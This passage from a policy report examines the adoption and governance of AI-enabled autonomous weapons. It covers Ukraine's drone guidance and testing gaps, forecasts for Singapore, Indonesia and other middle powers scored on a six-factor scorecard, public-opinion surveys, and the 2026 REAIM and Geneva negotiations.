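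The record is also least complete when the software is most independent. If jamming cuts the link, the operator loses the video that would show what the drone hit. Another drone is often filming near the front, but there may be none a hundred kilometres behind it.

This matters more on highways than in the empty strip between the armies. ISW reported that on 21 May 2026 the Russian-installed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on the road linking Russia with Crimea. Civilian and military trucks had therefore been sharing that road while Ukraine was stepping up its strikes. In such traffic, even accurate software that searched for trucks by itself would flag many civilian vehicles. Most of the civilians at risk there are residents of occupied Ukraine, whom Ukraine is fighting to free.

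Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies must establish how a system behaves before they field it, and may not rely instead on battlefield trial and error against real people. Withdrawing a bad system afterwards is not enough, because the attacks have already happened. The briefing covers software that advises commanders, not autonomous weapons, but its argument applies at least as well to a drone that has lost its link with its operator.

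Ukrainians answer that waiting also kills people. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the A1 centre, said in the Associated Press's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026) that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It’s about our survival." A guided drone that destroys a supply truck may save an infantry position that soldiers would otherwise die defending. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, some supporters even argue that governments have a duty to use any technology that takes soldiers out of danger.

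Avoiding delay is a good reason to skip a two-year trial programme, but not to skip checks that take two days. Ukraine already has the video, and developers could run each new version of their software on footage of buses, farm trucks and ambulances and count the false alarms before sending it to the front. The ministry reports that its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry doesn't report how often the software labels something else as enemy equipment, and its description of the training library lists only military targets. Measuring false alarms would delay very few drones and would show commanders where the software was safe to use.

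### What foreign buyers get

Ukraine almost stopped exporting arms after the 2022 invasion because it needed everything it made. In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would allow controlled exports of weapons it could spare. It had already begun to move some production abroad under its Build with Ukraine programme. Britain agreed to make the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, and early in 2026 a German-Ukrainian venture started making Ukrainian drones in Germany. Factories abroad are out of reach of most Russian missiles and give Ukraine access to European money.

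Joint production doesn't automatically bring European checks. Britain's rules on military AI apply to its own defence ministry and forces. Lawyers would have to review the Octopus under Article 36 if British forces adopted it, but if a factory in Britain sends its whole output to Ukraine, that duty falls on Ukraine.

Data may turn out to be the more important export. Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race* reports that Ukraine had 228 years' worth of drone video by 2024 and is offering to share its data with Britain, which funds an AI centre inside the Ukrainian ministry. Brave1 also sells a kind of testing through its Test in Ukraine scheme, launched in July 2025, in which foreign companies send weapons to Ukrainian units and get reports on how the weapons performed.

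A buyer of Ukrainian guidance probably gets better evidence than a buyer of Chinese or Turkish drones. The buyer can ask whether the software passed the ministry's trial, how it ranks and which units reordered it. But no known contract commits the seller to a false-alarm rate or to a list of the conditions in which the software fails. Combat footage from Ukraine could help a buyer measure both, if some of the footage were kept out of the training data. The results would still be for Ukrainian fields and Russian vehicles, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another.

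The rules are harder to export because most of them have not been published. Ukrainian operators do have legal guidance in *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. It explains that operators are criminally responsible for unlawful attacks they carry out, and commanders for unlawful orders they give or violations they should have known about. Putting a similar booklet in each crate would cost almost nothing, but a foreign army would need a version based on its own criminal law and would have to teach it.

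As a buyer, Ukraine faces the same problem. Perennial Autonomy developed the Hornet's guidance in-house, so Ukraine depends on an American company to explain how its best-known AI weapon recognises a truck. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, points out that states which import military AI also import the maker's training data and assumptions, and wants contracts to require makers to disclose both, along with any change in what the system can do. Ukraine has more bargaining power than most customers because Perennial Autonomy needs the combat record. In July 2026, when American Marines were launching the Hornet at a demonstration in California, Ukraine was already using thousands of them a month.

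### Ukraine and binding rules

Ukraine has already joined Additional Protocol I and endorsed the voluntary Political Declaration. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages.

According to the same article, Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media said Ukraine lacks regulation because ethical questions are not its first priority. A ministry can ban fully autonomous attacks without a wider policy, but such an internal ban is easy to change and gives other governments little indication of what treaty Ukraine would sign. Ukraine has neither campaigned for an international ban, as Pakistan has, nor set out its objections as fully as India has.

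Ukraine's practice gives a better idea of what it could accept. In *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), Tsvok told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that the question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy. He wants software in every part of an attack, with a person still in the loop. A treaty that used the Geneva definition would not restrict that arrangement.

Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls a requirement for human approval of every strike "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. It proposes instead to hold commanders responsible for two earlier decisions, which program a drone runs and which areas it may attack. This would suit a Hornet searching for targets along a highway, and it is close to the limits on target types and areas in the Geneva draft. But the commander would have to know how the program behaves among civilian traffic, which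 Ukraine's combat data doesn't measure.

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be harder for Ukraine to accept. The ministry's training library includes infantry, and its software already detects enemy personnel. The ban would apply only if Ukraine let drones, rather than operators, choose which soldiers to attack, but Russian jamming gives Ukraine a reason to do that.

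## Singapore, Indonesia and others: predicting which states come next

Ukraine adopted guided drones while fighting for its survival, but most middle powers are at peace and can choose more slowly. The most detailed study of how such states might choose is *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, a doctoral thesis on Singapore and Indonesia by the Australian researcher Austin Wyatt. Wyatt applies Horowitz's theory to autonomous weapons. According to that theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The thesis uses evidence up to mid-2019, before anyone had clearly used an autonomous weapon in battle.

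### Wyatt's criteria and his two forecasts

Wyatt judged each state on five criteria:

1. the threats it faces;
2. its resources, meaning its budget, its arms industry and its ability to buy abroad;
3. its organisation, which covers what the force sees as its main job, how much it experiments and how set in its ways it has become;
4. whether the public would accept the weapons;
5. whether the force can work out new ways of fighting or copy someone else's.

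He thought a state following the pioneers would need little money, because the weapons are cheap and much of the technology is civilian. It would need a moderate ability to reorganise if it wanted its own way of using them, and less if it copied others.

| Criterion | Singapore | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Terrorism, piracy, regional tension | Internal conflict, piracy, regional tension |
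| Budget | Medium | Medium |
| Arms industry | High | Low |
| Ability to buy abroad | Medium | Medium |
| Investment in experiments | High | Low |
| Public acceptance | Expected | Expected |
| Copying foreign ways of fighting | Strong record | Little evidence |

Wyatt expected Indonesia to adopt autonomous systems late and on a small scale. It would buy supervised systems off the shelf for patrols and surveillance, stay neutral between the United States and China, and work with its neighbours or other developing countries. Indonesia had shown a prototype sentry gun with some autonomy in 2018, but he thought its army was focused on internal security and had too little money for research.

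Wyatt expected Singapore to adopt more autonomous weapons, but selectively. Its population is ageing, so it would want machines that let it manage with fewer soldiers. It would avoid long-range strike drones, which might alarm Malaysia and Indonesia. If someone threatened Singapore directly, Wyatt thought it would adopt autonomous weapons quickly and probably succeed.

Both forecasts describe what each state would do after a "demonstration point", the moment when a weapon first shows its full worth in war. Ukraine has arguably provided that demonstration for terminal guidance, but no one has yet done so for weapons that search for their own targets. Events up to 2026 therefore test only part of what Wyatt predicted.

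### What the two states had done by 2026

Singapore has behaved much as Wyatt expected. It still has no known large, reusable armed drones. Aviation Week's *Singapore Tests Chinook-Launched Drones* reports that its air force has begun testing small first-person-view drones launched from transport helicopters. Wyatt also pointed to plans for warships that would carry uncrewed boats and aircraft, and Singapore launched the first of these ships in October 2025.

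Two weapons that the army confirmed in October 2026 are harder to classify. AsiaOne's *Singapore Army unveils new automated artillery, precision strike systems* (2026) describes a truck-mounted gun and a truck-mounted launcher. The gun is "fully automated" in loading and aiming, but people still choose its targets. According to Shephard's *Singapore confirms fully automated SIGMA SPH as new precision-strike system emerges*, Singapore has not disclosed what kind of weapon the launcher fires or whether the launcher is in service. It could fire ordinary guided missiles or weapons that search for their own targets.

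Indonesia has bought more drones than Wyatt's ratings would suggest. He mentioned that the Chinese CH-4 would suit its forces, and Indonesia soon had six. *Indonesia buys 12 Anka drones from Turkey's TAI business* (Tarigan, 2023) reported that the air force, army and navy would share the order. In 2025 Indonesia agreed to take 60 Bayraktar TB3s and nine Akincis from Baykar, and to build drones with the company in Indonesia.

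Indonesia then turned to expendable drones. In August, Defence Minister Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin said the country would deploy a domestically made "kamikaze drone", according to Antara News' *Indonesia to deploy homegrown "kamikaze drone", says minister* (2026). A week later, the ministry had eight measures ready to speed up drone development, according to Antara News' *Defense Ministry maps out eight steps to expedite drone development* (2026). A person may pilot a "kamikaze drone" all the way to impact, so the announcement is not evidence of autonomy.

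Indonesia has bought far more armed drones than the state Wyatt rated more able. This doesn't refute his ratings, which mostly measure whether a force could use a weapon well. Indonesia wanted the drones and found willing sellers, but nobody outside its forces knows yet whether it can use 60 of them well.

Wyatt expected Indonesia to seek partners in Southeast Asia or elsewhere in the developing world, and he was partly right. In October 2026 it signed a defence production pact with Turkey, Qatar and Pakistan (Antara News, *Indonesia, Türkiye, Qatar, Pakistan forge defense production pact*, 2026). But he had in mind an alliance to offset a stronger power, and this pact is about manufacturing. Pakistan, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, will now help Indonesia, a neighbour of Singapore, make weapons, possibly including drones.

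Wyatt was most wrong about who would sell the weapons. He examined the United States, China, Israel and South Korea as the main exporters of uncrewed weapons, and added Russia and Britain as developers active in the region. He imagined Indonesia buying an advanced Russian fighter with a robotic wingman, since it had agreed to buy 11 Su-35s. Indonesia dropped that purchase, and Turkey, which he did not examine as a seller, became its main source of drones.

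Joshua Goldfarb, a US Air Force officer, reviewed the later book version, *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He called it a snapshot of a fast-changing field and questioned how cheap these weapons are. He argued that the autonomous part may cost little, but a long-range aircraft or warship to put it in does not. That is true of the weapons that would change the balance of power in Southeast Asia, but much less true of small expendable drones, whose capabilities had barely been demonstrated when Wyatt collected his evidence.

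### Software is easier to move than an aircraft

Wyatt borrowed from Horowitz the idea that artificial intelligence resembles the combustion engine more than the aircraft carrier. Whether a navy has a carrier is clear, but engines went into lorries, ships and aircraft at different times, so no single date marked a country's adoption of them. A military can likewise add autonomy by degrees, first to navigation, then to the last seconds of an attack, then to the choice of target.

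A state can also acquire AI-enabled weapons without importing them. A manufacturer can update the software on drones the state already flies or license a targeting program to a local factory, or the state can buy small add-on computers. Steckler reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. At that price, equipping 10,000 drones would cost $3 million, less than a fifth of what Croatia paid for each TB2 with its weapons and training.

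A register of arms transfers would probably miss all three. For example, *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports a partnership between an American maker of autonomy software and Singapore's main arms company, which plan to use AI to improve how drones work with each other and with people. The armed forces have not bought anything under this deal. If the software later ended up in a Singaporean weapon, the register would show no transfer, because no foreign weapon would have crossed the border.

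The size of a state's existing drone fleet is better evidence of how soon it could field an autonomous weapon than the number of its recent deals. A state with thousands of small drones, some spare onboard computing power and a friendly supplier may be weeks away, while a state with excellent engineers and no drones may be years away. However, the cheapest drones can't be upgraded because they lack the necessary processor.

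Some autonomous systems remain hard to buy because the data they need is scarce. Wyatt gives the example of a torpedo that lies in wait on the seabed. Someone has to supply it with data on the enemy's ships before a war starts, and a commercial firm may not be able to collect enough. Indonesia would have a similar problem if it wanted software that could tell a pirate's boat from a fisherman's, since footage of Russian trucks would not help train it. Steckler reports that even American uncrewed ships are worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins, because there is so little footage to train them on.

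A state also needs people who can design trials and are allowed to report bad results, and officers who know when not to use the weapon. A supplier can lend experts for a few months, but the state itself has to develop the habit of listening to them.

### The organisation can be the bottleneck

If organisational problems slow the United States, which has the money, the data centres and many of the best AI companies, they could slow any country. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the American forces into eight groups. Only one, technical limits, is mainly about whether the technology works. The others are culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the need for human decisions.

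Steckler's most telling case is the Shadow, an old surveillance drone that the army paired with Apache attack helicopters under one command from 2014. The drone was slow to launch, could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and distracted their overloaded crews. Units began going to war without their Shadows. The army continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it gave Steckler's squadron an award partly for its commitment to the idea. According to Steckler, officers gained by reporting success and had few ways to report failure.

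Shadows had worked well for the infantry, who valued them as a way to see over the next hill. The aircraft had changed little, but it had moved to an organisation that treated it as an accessory to helicopters.

In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in the Red Sea, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. A defence official told Steckler the story to illustrate what happens when software arrives without training or doctrine. The captain may well have been right. For assurance purposes, a commander who declines a program he doesn't understand is doing his job, and whoever sent it without an explanation is at fault.

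The Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. It came with no new doctrine, so units received weapons without guidance on how to use them.

These findings may apply less to a middle power. American forces are unusually large, and decades of superiority have given them little reason to change. A smaller force has fewer offices to persuade. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and Steckler expects that a war with an equal opponent would remove most of the obstacles, though not all. He also relies heavily on interviews and his own service, and the Shadow was a single badly chosen aircraft. The evidence supports the conclusion that money and engineers are not enough, but it doesn't show that Singapore would be as slow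 as the US Army.

Singapore's government may share this worry. In November 2026 Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing said AI and robotics were advancing faster than militaries could adapt, according to CNA's *Defence technology* (2026).

### A scorecard

These findings and the statistical studies of armed drones suggest six factors for predicting whether a state will field a weapon that can search an area and attack without a person choosing the individual target. Each factor can be scored from 0 to 2. The prediction excludes guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, because dozens of states have had them for decades.

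| Factor | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | No likely attacker | Rivals or lasting internal violence | Recent attack, or a hostile neighbour able to attack |
| Technical base | Imports finished weapons | Builds drones with foreign help | Designs its own drones and software |
| Willing seller | None | One, or strict terms | Several |
| Organisation | Little record of changing how it fights | Some | Experiments, trains and adapts |
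| Status-seeking | Treats arms as a plain necessity | Some interest in prestige | Presents arms as proof of national rank |
| Weak restraint at home | Government wants a binding ban or strict treaty | Published limits or open argument | Little visible restraint |

Restraint is scored backwards, so a high number always makes adoption more likely. The highest possible total is 12.

Singapore gets 1 for threat, because it has uneasy neighbours but nobody is attacking it. It gets 2 each for its technical base, its choice of sellers and its organisation, following Wyatt's ratings. It gets 0 for status, since it takes care not to look aggressive, and 2 for weak restraint, because Wyatt found little sign that the public would object:

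1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 9

Indonesia gets 1 for threat. Wyatt rated its arms industry low, but it now builds some drones and has foreign partners, so it gets 1 for its technical base. China and Turkey both sell to it, which makes 2. Organisation gets 0, because Wyatt found little investment in experiments and an announcement of eight steps is not yet a change. Status gets 2, since he describes arms as part of a national push for recognition. Weak restraint gets 2:

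1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8

The two states' totals are almost equal, but they score high on opposite factors. Adding up the scores lets Indonesia's ambition make up for its weak organisation, which is wrong if organisation is a requirement, as Horowitz's theory implies. The total is more useful split into two parts. Threat, status and weak restraint measure how much a government wants the weapon, while technical base, sellers and organisation measure whether it could get and use it.

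| State | Threat | Technical base | Seller | Organisation | Status | Weak restraint | Wants it (of 6) | Can do it (of 6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Poland | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| UAE | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Singapore | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
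| Australia | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Indonesia | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Brazil | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Another analyst could easily change any of these scores by a point, so the order of the first seven means little, and only Brazil's last place is clear. All eight states score 2 for sellers, so that column doesn't affect the ranking. In the 2010s those scores would have differed sharply, because most democracies had trouble finding anyone who would sell them armed drones.

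The split closely matches past purchases. The four states that scored highest for wanting the weapon (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Indonesia) have all bought large armed drones. The other four are not known to have put any into service, though three of them scored highest for ability. This is weaker evidence than the close match suggests, because the status scores partly reflect those same purchases, and South Korea has little use for large slow drones but could use small expendable ones.

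### Who has them and who may

South Korea is the only one of the eight reported to have a weapon of this kind, the radar-homing Harpy. It faces North Korea with fewer and fewer conscripts to draw on, and its forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to 450,000. In 2024 it ordered Polish Warmates, small loitering munitions that an operator aims, and in 2025 its defence ministry announced a plan to teach 500,000 soldiers to use drones.

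One of the few documented cases of buyers asking for human control also comes from South Korea. DoDAAM built its Super aEgis II sentry gun to fire by itself, but told the BBC in 2015 that all its customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The company then required an operator to approve the shot. The UAE was among the buyers. Under the Geneva chair's reading, the gun would still be an autonomous weapon if an operator could switch it back to firing by itself.

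Poland, the UAE and Australia already field loitering munitions, so a change of software could take them across the line.

Poland makes the Warmate loitering munition. In 2025 it signed a framework agreement for about 10,000 of them, a few months before some 20 Russian drones crossed into its airspace. It scores 2 for weak restraint because it left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, effective February 2026. A government that has just decided to bring back mines seems unlikely to object to a munition that recognises tanks. Of the eight states, Poland is the closest to fielding an AI-enabled autonomous weapon and has the most obvious reason to hurry.

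In 2022 the UAE's state-owned arms group, EDGE, displayed drones designed to attack in swarms. In November 2025 EDGE formed a joint venture with the American company Anduril to make the Omen drone, and the UAE promised to acquire 50. The UAE depends more on foreign engineers than Poland does. Its forces have used drones abroad, and Iran's attacks in 2026 gave it a reason to want weapons that can find launchers quickly.

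Australia bought the Switchblade in 2024. In September 2025 it committed A$1.7 billion to the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine. That December its Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Communications are poor under water, so a submarine that attacks ships would have to make more of its own decisions than an aircraft would. Of the eight states, Australia has the most developed rules on layered human control. It may get autonomous weapons later than Poland, but with a better understanding of them.

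Saudi Arabia owns armed drones from China and agreed in 2023 to buy Turkish Akinci drones and build some of them at home. Iran attacked it with large numbers of drones in 2026. Saudi Arabia has the money and the motive to acquire autonomous weapons, but has long relied on foreign contractors to keep its equipment working. If it does acquire them, they will probably come as a finished package, and the people who understand the software will work for the seller.

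Brazil flies Israeli-made drones for surveillance, and in 2023 the Brazilian company XMobots and the European missile maker MBDA agreed to arm a Brazilian drone. EDGE bought half of a Brazilian missile company the same year, so Brazil would have little trouble finding a partner. But it has no enemy that would justify the expense, and its diplomats have supported binding international rules on autonomous weapons.

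All six of these states have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges them to review any such weapon before using it. Singapore and Indonesia have not joined, though Singapore announced principles in 2021 under which its military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust.

The columns for organisation and technical base also give a rough idea of which states could test a weapon as well as buy it. By that measure, South Korea, Singapore and Australia are well placed, while Saudi Arabia and Indonesia are the most likely to own weapons they can't test.

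### Does public opinion hold governments back?

Campaigners often cite polls that show majorities against autonomous weapons. An Ipsos poll from December 2018, which Wyatt cites, found that 61% of people in 26 countries opposed them. In South Korea and Turkey the figure was about three-quarters, among the highest in the poll. Both governments nevertheless came out against a pre-emptive ban, and Turkey continued to export the Kargu-2.

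A larger and more careful survey found milder opposition. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

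The autonomous system scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). It averaged 4.15 in Germany, 4.42 in France and 4.65 in Italy. These scores are lukewarm, but far from a public demand for a ban.

The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.17 out of 7 in Germany and 6.13 in Britain. Many respondents must therefore have endorsed the principle and still given a middling or favourable mark to a weapon that breaks it. The wording probably helps explain this. The survey described a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. A government that wanted public support would also choose the defensive wording.

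The survey also found that people who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military uses, and people who thought force was sometimes necessary were somewhat more favourable. People who worried about AI's risks were also slightly more supportive, possibly because they feared that other countries would get it first. Moral objections to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for military AI overall, though they lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon.

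None of the eight states in the scorecard was in that survey, but Brazil was in another, an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Rosendorf, Smetana and two colleagues gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China different information about the risks of targeting and about the enemy. The information about risks affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but support did not differ significantly according to whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This suggests that error rates could matter politically if they were published.

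Neither study covered what governments did, so the case that public opinion restrains them rests on examples, and few are good. Google's employees had more influence than voters. After thousands of them protested in 2018, the company let a Pentagon contract for AI image analysis lapse, but it dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. In Turkey, STM changed its drone's brochure after bad publicity, but probably not the drone itself. In Indonesia, Gadjah Mada University joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018, with no visible effect on the defence ministry.

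Public opinion can't restrain a government when people don't know what it is buying. Wyatt noted that both Singapore and Indonesia make military decisions with little public scrutiny, and Singapore's undisclosed launcher is a fair example. Public opinion might matter more in a democracy after a scandal, for instance if a Polish or Australian weapon were filmed killing a family, but by then the weapon would already be in service.

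So the restraint column probably deserves less weight than the others. Without it, the totals out of 10 are 9 for South Korea, 8 for Poland and the UAE, 7 for Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Australia, 6 for Indonesia and 5 for Brazil. Brazil is still last, but by one point instead of three. The lack of a threat is the main thing keeping Brazil from buying.

### What would prove the forecast wrong

The scorecard's predictions can be tested only if they include odds and a date. Converting its points into odds is a matter of judgement, but reasonable estimates of the chance of fielding such a weapon by the end of 2030 would be 70% each for Poland and the UAE, 50% each for Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Australia, 35% for Indonesia and 10% for Brazil. South Korea is left out because it reportedly has one already.

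On those odds, between three and four of the seven states should have such a weapon by then (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 3.35). If the states decided independently, the chance would be about 6% for one or none and about 3% for six or seven, and either result would be strong evidence against the forecast. But the states watch the same wars and buy from the same companies, so extreme results are more likely than these figures suggest and would be somewhat weaker evidence against the forecast.

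The order could also be wrong. If Brazil fielded such a weapon before Poland and the UAE, threat would matter much less than the scores imply. If Saudi Arabia or Indonesia fielded one and published sound trials, the low scores for organisation would look like prejudice. If a treaty led the main sellers to stop, the sellers column would matter again, and most of the 2s in it would be wrong.

The worst difficulty is that a state can make a weapon autonomous through a software update, which satellites cannot detect. A state could do this in 2028 and outsiders might still not know in 2030, so a low count of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that few states had such weapons. The best evidence would be a maker's description of what its software can do, a budget document, a published legal review or wreckage with a readable program, such as that of the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.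 More information will probably come from Poland's budget and Australia's parliament than from the UAE or Singapore, so a count of confirmed cases in 2030 is likely to overrepresent democracies.

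## International rules: the REAIM summits and the Geneva talks of 2026

If the forecast is roughly right, by 2030 three or four more middle powers will have weapons that choose their own targets. International rules might persuade those governments to test the weapons first and limit their use. Governments are discussing such rules in two forums. The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which middle powers began in 2023, produce voluntary principles for every military use of AI. The Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover only autonomous weapons and could lead to a treaty. In 2026 the number of states endorsing the REAIM documents fell by about two-fifths. The Geneva experts agreed on a text, but governments could not agree on whether it should become law.

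### How rules spread from state to state

Political scientists call a shared expectation about proper behaviour a norm. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), argued that a successful norm has a life cycle:

1. Emergence: campaigners and a few governments try to persuade others.
2. Cascade: once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, often because they want to look respectable.
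3. Internalisation: officials follow the norm out of habit, and law and professional training pass it on.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade rarely starts until about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Their example was the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997. More than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states accept a norm, because some can defeat its purpose by refusing. For landmines, those were the states that produced the weapons. Britain and France joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

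More than a third of the UN's 193 members now support negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which by numbers alone should have been the tipping point. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), making up 55% of its 128 members. But the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, which all make such weapons, don't want binding rules.

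The life cycle also does not explain well why norms weaken. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had presumably internalised the ban on mines as fully as any other member, but they left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), argues instead that local leaders reshape a foreign norm to fit existing practice and drop the parts that clash. In the 1990s ASEAN accepted a European idea of holding security talks with rivals because it suited ASEAN's habit of quiet consultation, but made the talks looser and more informal. It rejected proposals to let members intervene in one another's affairs because intervention would have broken its most important rule.

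Acharya's theory fits the middle powers well. India prefers the phrase "human judgement" to "human control" and wrote its own framework for evaluating military AI. Turkey accepts human control but holds that it need not be constant. Such adaptation can be sincere, and a rule that officials wrote may last longer than one they copied. But a government can also remove the part of a rule that would have stopped it from fielding a weapon. A fair way to tell the difference is to check whether any official gained the power to delay or reject a weapon.

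Some states sign a rule and change nothing. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 work on organisations that adopt formal procedures to look legitimate and then carry on as before. The political scientist Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), added that some states do the reverse and follow a treaty they never joined. The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I provides examples of every combination:

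| | Known to review its weapons | Not known to |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the protocol | Australia, Britain | Most of its more than 170 members |
| Did not join | United States | Iran |

A list of signatories therefore reveals little about who tests weapons. It does reveal which governments other people can embarrass for not testing them.

### Three REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, with Singapore among its partners, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each ended with a document that governments could endorse.

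In the 2023 Call to Action, governments acknowledged that adopting AI too slowly could leave an army behind, but adopting it without enough testing could cause harm. They agreed that people remain responsible for decisions, that soldiers should understand the limits of the systems they use, and that states should write national frameworks.

The 2024 Blueprint for Action was more practical. Governments that endorsed it supported legal reviews, test and evaluation procedures, training and continuous monitoring. They agreed to keep people appropriately involved in military AI, including through human judgement and control over the use of force. The 20 principles in the 2026 document, Pathways to Action, cover human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training, and information-sharing by states about their national oversight where security allows.

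None of the documents gives an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of trials, so an army could run only three trials and still say it had followed the principles. Nobody checks whether states do what they endorsed.

About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two REAIM documents. China endorsed the first but not the second, and the United States endorsed both. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the third, and the United States and China did not. Those that did included South Korea, Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. India has not endorsed any of the three.

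Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, blame the drop on international politics. The Trump administration had unsettled America's relations with its allies, and governments unsure of their position were reluctant to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. A tougher text is a less likely explanation, since the 2026 principles resemble the earlier ones. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the fall looks like a cascade in reverse, in which some governments that had signed because others did stopped signing when those others stopped.

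It is hard to say how much the absence of 25 or so states matters. It matters little if they were never going to test anything. South Korea's signature is also weaker evidence of support for firm rules than it appears, because South Korea reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva nine months later. But this could count in REAIM's favour, since its voluntary principles attracted a weapon maker that a treaty would have put off.

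### What the Geneva experts agreed in September

The Geneva group's last session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after three years of work. Much of what would matter to a buyer of autonomous weapons changed during the final week.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Needed to comply with international law, with regard for ethics | Needed to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict; the reference to ethics is gone |
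| Legal review | States should review new weapons and significant changes to old ones | Reviews remain, but Turkey says they follow each state's existing obligations |
| Testing | Tests so that people understand the weapon; functions that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects; the references to those four qualities are gone |
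| Making and selling | States shall not make or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |

The definition changed too. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the final version, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by the person operating them. India had asked for similar words about lethal effect, which seemed likely to exclude anti-radar weapons. But the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the test of capability also applied to the manner of attack. On his reading, a Harpy is covered if its warhead can kill a radar's crew, whatever it was built to destroy.

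Sari worries mainly about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", so a weather station supplying data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon. In den Bosch said the new words meant much the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may identify it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one attack to the next. If every possible part belongs to the weapon, lawyers may have to review sensors and software that have never been used in an attack.

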